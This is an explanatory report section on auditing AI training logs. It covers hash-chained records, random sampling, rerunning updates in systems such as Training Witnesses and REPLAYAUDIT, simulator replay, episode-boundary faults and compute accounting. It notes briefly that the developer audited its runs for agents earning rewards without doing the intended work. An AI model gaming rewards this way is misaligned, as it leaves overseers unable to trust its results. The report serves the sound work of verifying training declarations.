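A developer could change its log after learning what an inspector planned to check. To prevent this, it can chain the records together with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes if the file does. Each code also depends on the one before:

h_t = H(h_(t−1), record_t)

where H is the hash function and h_t is the code after record t. Changing record 500 changes every later code, so an outside body that holds only the last one can detect the change. The procedure would be:

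1. Before training, the developer gives the outside body hashes of the starting model, the training code and the counting rule.
2. When a rollout ends, the software adds its records to the chain. It also adds a record of each update, listing the rollouts that entered it.
3. When training ends, the developer hands over the final code, which seals the log.
4. The outside body then uses random numbers that nobody could have predicted to select rollouts and updates.
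5. The developer opens the selected records, and the inspector checks them against the chain.
6. The inspector recounts the turns, tool calls and spans in the selected rollouts and compares them with the declaration.
7. The inspector reruns the selected updates and checks that they produce the recorded model.

Recounting needs only an ordinary computer, so the sample of rollouts can be large. If 1% of 100,000 rollouts have a false count, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the developer concentrated its long tasks in ten rollouts, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including one of them. The inspector should also select rollouts with probability proportional to their total tokens.

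### Rerunning the updates

An inspector can rerun an update to test whether the logged rollouts produced the model. The same starting weights, data and settings should give the same new weights. The inspector doesn't have to run the agent again or contact any tools, because the recorded text contains their results.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that fingerprints the model before and after every update. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, which is much faster than saving a full copy. It also hashes the training data. Once these entries are in the log, a number calculated from them determines whether the software reruns the update, so the developer can't know in advance which updates will be checked.

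Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For the largest, the system made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. Rerunning 1% of updates caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough text to affect the model meaningfully.

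That rate would be too low for much reinforcement learning, which can involve far fewer updates. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 for 200 steps. If ten of those steps were false, rerunning each step with a probability of 1% would have about a 10% chance of catching any of the false ones. A rate of 20% would raise the chance to 89% but require much more computation.

The reruns also take place on the developer's own machines. The working version relies for speed on a disguised program that monitors the rest of the system. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. A regulator would have good reason to question that assumption if a large company had a strong incentive to cheat.

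*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which an outside auditor reruns parts of the training. The system is designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company logs every step, regularly saves the complete training state and seals the log. The auditor then selects steps, loads the last state saved before each one and repeats the training from there.

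In their main test, Xia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of the size of an update at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, which was step 35. It stopped there after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

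To make training exactly repeatable, the training company has to use slower settings that fix the order in which computer chips add numbers, because a different order can give slightly different results. These settings and the logging added 13.4% to 49.9% to the training time of the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the text. The auditor also needed the same type of chip and the same software. Under those conditions, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps exactly, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. All the tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

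Xia and colleagues also tried directing the auditor towards steps with unusual reported values, using their knowledge of the planted faults to set the number of checks. The median audit time fell by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but rose by 38% when the fault was skipped updates, which didn't stand out. A developer writes its own reports and could make false ones look ordinary, so random selection is safer for declarations.

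A successful audit shows only that the checked intervals match the sealed records. Xia and colleagues say it doesn't establish whether the rest of the history is correct or how much computation the company used.

Neither system was tested on reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma's method could in principle be used there, since the method works for any self-contained update. But a successful rerun wouldn't prove that the labels in the log were right. If a developer recorded a helper's message as a search result, the update would come out the same, because the loss mask excludes both. An inspector would need the server logs to find the missing helper.

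### Rerunning the environment

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) tested a log of reinforcement learning, although with very small networks and no language model. The tasks were CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a jointed arm. The software added every action and update to a hash chain. A checker then repeated the recorded actions in the simulator from the same starting conditions and compared the results.

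More than 2.8 million steps matched exactly on the reward and on two markers, one for an attempt that reached its natural end and one for an attempt that the software cut off. An inspector could therefore calculate episode lengths from the log and confirm that the simulator ended each attempt where the log recorded it. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log without recalculating the chain, the checker rejected the copy at the first step.

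An early version of the software included a field in the hash that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates could produce different codes. For any official format, the outside body would have to specify exactly which fields to hash.

Liu says these checks don't show that the logger was honest. A developer could invent a series of actions, run them through the simulator and record the results. The chain would be intact and the simulator would reproduce every step, even if the agent had never taken those actions in training.

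| System | Training tested | What the checker reruns |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Witnesses* | Pretraining of language models | A random sample of updates |
| *REPLAYAUDIT* | Fine-tuning of language models with LoRA | Selected updates and the steps leading up to them |
| *Auditability Is Not One Property* | Reinforcement learning of small networks in simulators | Actions in the simulator |

None of these systems covers reinforcement learning of language models with live tools. Unlike a simulator, which will return the same state tomorrow, a search engine may return different pages, and an agent that ordered medicines can't repeat the order for an inspection.

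For live tools, the inspector could take the recorded results as given and check the model's output. The inspector would load the policy, give it the recorded input and calculate the probability of the recorded output. If that differed greatly from the probability in the server's log, a different model might have written the output. The log would have to identify the policy version that generated each token, because some Avalon-M1 rollouts started under one version and finished under a later one. The inspector would also have to allow for small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that recalculates its probabilities.

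The inspector needs other evidence to check recorded tool results. If the model searched a fixed collection of documents during training, the inspector can repeat the searches. If it used an outside service, the provider's logs could confirm that a request took place, even if the answer has since changed. That would be enough for a tool-call count, which doesn't depend on whether the answer was correct.

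### How episodes end in practice

An inspector also needs to know when each episode ended, which can be unclear. An Avalon-M1 rollout could end when a tool result marked the task as finished, when the lead agent sent a final message, or when time ran out. The time limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end.

Zarov and colleagues audited their own training throughout the run, mainly to find ways agents were earning rewards without doing the intended work. Every one to three days, they extracted a record of each session, including all its tool results, its errors and the reason it finished. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments. They checked for sessions with more than one final result, results accepted after the final one and rewards that weren't finite numbers. They also rebuilt what the three highest-scoring sessions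 in each environment had submitted, to see what it did.

The audits led to 305 fixes in the software for 114 environments. Several types of fault affected where an episode ended or which result counted:

| Problem | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| A submission that received no grade ended the episode | 24 |
| The software could grade repeat submissions again | 48 |
| A technical failure, such as running out of memory, ended the session | 49 |
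| Agents working at the same time interfered with shared files, counters or graders | 24 |

The figure for repeat submissions counts every environment that adopted the fix, so the fault may have occurred in fewer. The numbers are still large for environments the developer had audited before training. A log can accurately record where an episode stopped even if it stopped because of a fault rather than because the task ended.

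Suppose the lead submits the medicines briefing and receives a grade of 0.6. It then makes 12 more model calls, submits a better version and receives 0.8. If training uses both grades, the episode under the draft wording is 140 calls long for the first grade and 152 for the second. A log that stopped at the first submission would miss the longer episode. The record should therefore include why each episode ended and any later calls or grades.

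These audits show that automated checks can cover many sessions during training. But the developer was checking its own logs for mistakes and loopholes, and nobody was trying to hide anything from it.

### Training that is missing from the log

An accurate log of half the training proves little, because all the long rollouts could be in the other half. Sampling the log can't reveal the missing records, since an inspector can select only records that are in it.

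The sequence of model versions helps with part of the problem. The model's fingerprint after one update should match its fingerprint before the next, and the last fingerprint should match that of the finished model. *Training Witnesses* includes both checks. If a developer removed 40 updates from the middle of a log, the fingerprints on either side of the gap wouldn't match.

The developer could leave out the starting model's earlier training, calls by frozen helpers, discarded rollouts or another model's attempts used as examples, and the sequence would still look complete. Under the draft wording, some of these count towards the declaration, but their records would still be missing. An inspector would need a separate log for every model that contributed, going back to the start of that model's training.

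Testing the model itself can sometimes reveal missing tasks. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, without using the training logs. For each task, the method samples several answers from both versions and measures how much the success rate and the probabilities of the answers have changed. A larger change suggests that the developer trained on that task.

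On mathematics problems, the method gave a task used in training a higher score than an unused one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 70% for tasks that involved using tools or following instructions. The method was less reliable when the original model could already solve the task, because training then had little to change. An inspector who suspected that a log left out a particular set of tasks could use these scores as supporting evidence, but they wouldn't show how many turns or tool calls the model had used on those tasks.

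### Comparing the log with computing time

Computing time offers a broader check for missing training. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) laid the groundwork by proposing to monitor the specialised chips used for large training runs. The chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained them. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply.

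In reinforcement learning, a snapshot that didn't match any logged model version could reveal an undeclared training run or a frozen helper, but it wouldn't show how many calls the helper made.

Later work has concentrated on testing the training records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), tested these records using the fact that a model temporarily fits recently seen data unusually well. Liu and Sharma found this method reasonably fast but unable to detect added, undeclared data reliably, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to find training that a developer left out.

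An inspector can also estimate how much computation the logged tokens should have required and compare it with what the chips did. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × U

where P is the number of model parameters used for each token, G is the number of tokens the model processes while the agents work, and U is the number it processes during updates.

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 briefings with a model that uses 12 billion parameters per token. Each briefing involves 300,000 tokens, including what the agents read, and the update processes all of them once. The total is about 2.9 × 10^21 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice would need 2,000 hours. If the developer's chips were busy for 5,000 hours in total, 3,000 of those hours don't correspond to anything in the log.

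The developer could object that chips are much less efficient when they generate text one token at a time. If the chips ran at only 10% of their maximum speed while the agents worked, the same logged work would account for 3,500 hours and the gap would fall to 1,500 hours. The inspector could narrow the range by rerunning some of the logged work on the same chips and timing it. The developer would also have to account for other uses of the chips, such as serving customers.

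The inspector would need data on chip activity, because the length of a rollout is a poor measure of it. In Avalon-M1's software, the same chips alternate between running agents and updating the model, and tool calls continue during the updates. Requests to the model can also wait a long time in a queue. Zarov and colleagues therefore estimated how long agents had worked by assuming a fixed speed of 19 tokens per second and adding the tools' running time.

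With reasonably good measurements, this comparison could expose a developer who left out half its training, but one who left out a twentieth could probably attribute the difference to inefficiency. The comparison can't detect false episode boundaries, because dividing the same tokens into more episodes doesn't change the computation. It also doesn't cover helpers on another company's servers or scripts that run on ordinary processors. To check those, the inspector would need the other company's usage records and the developer's tool logs.
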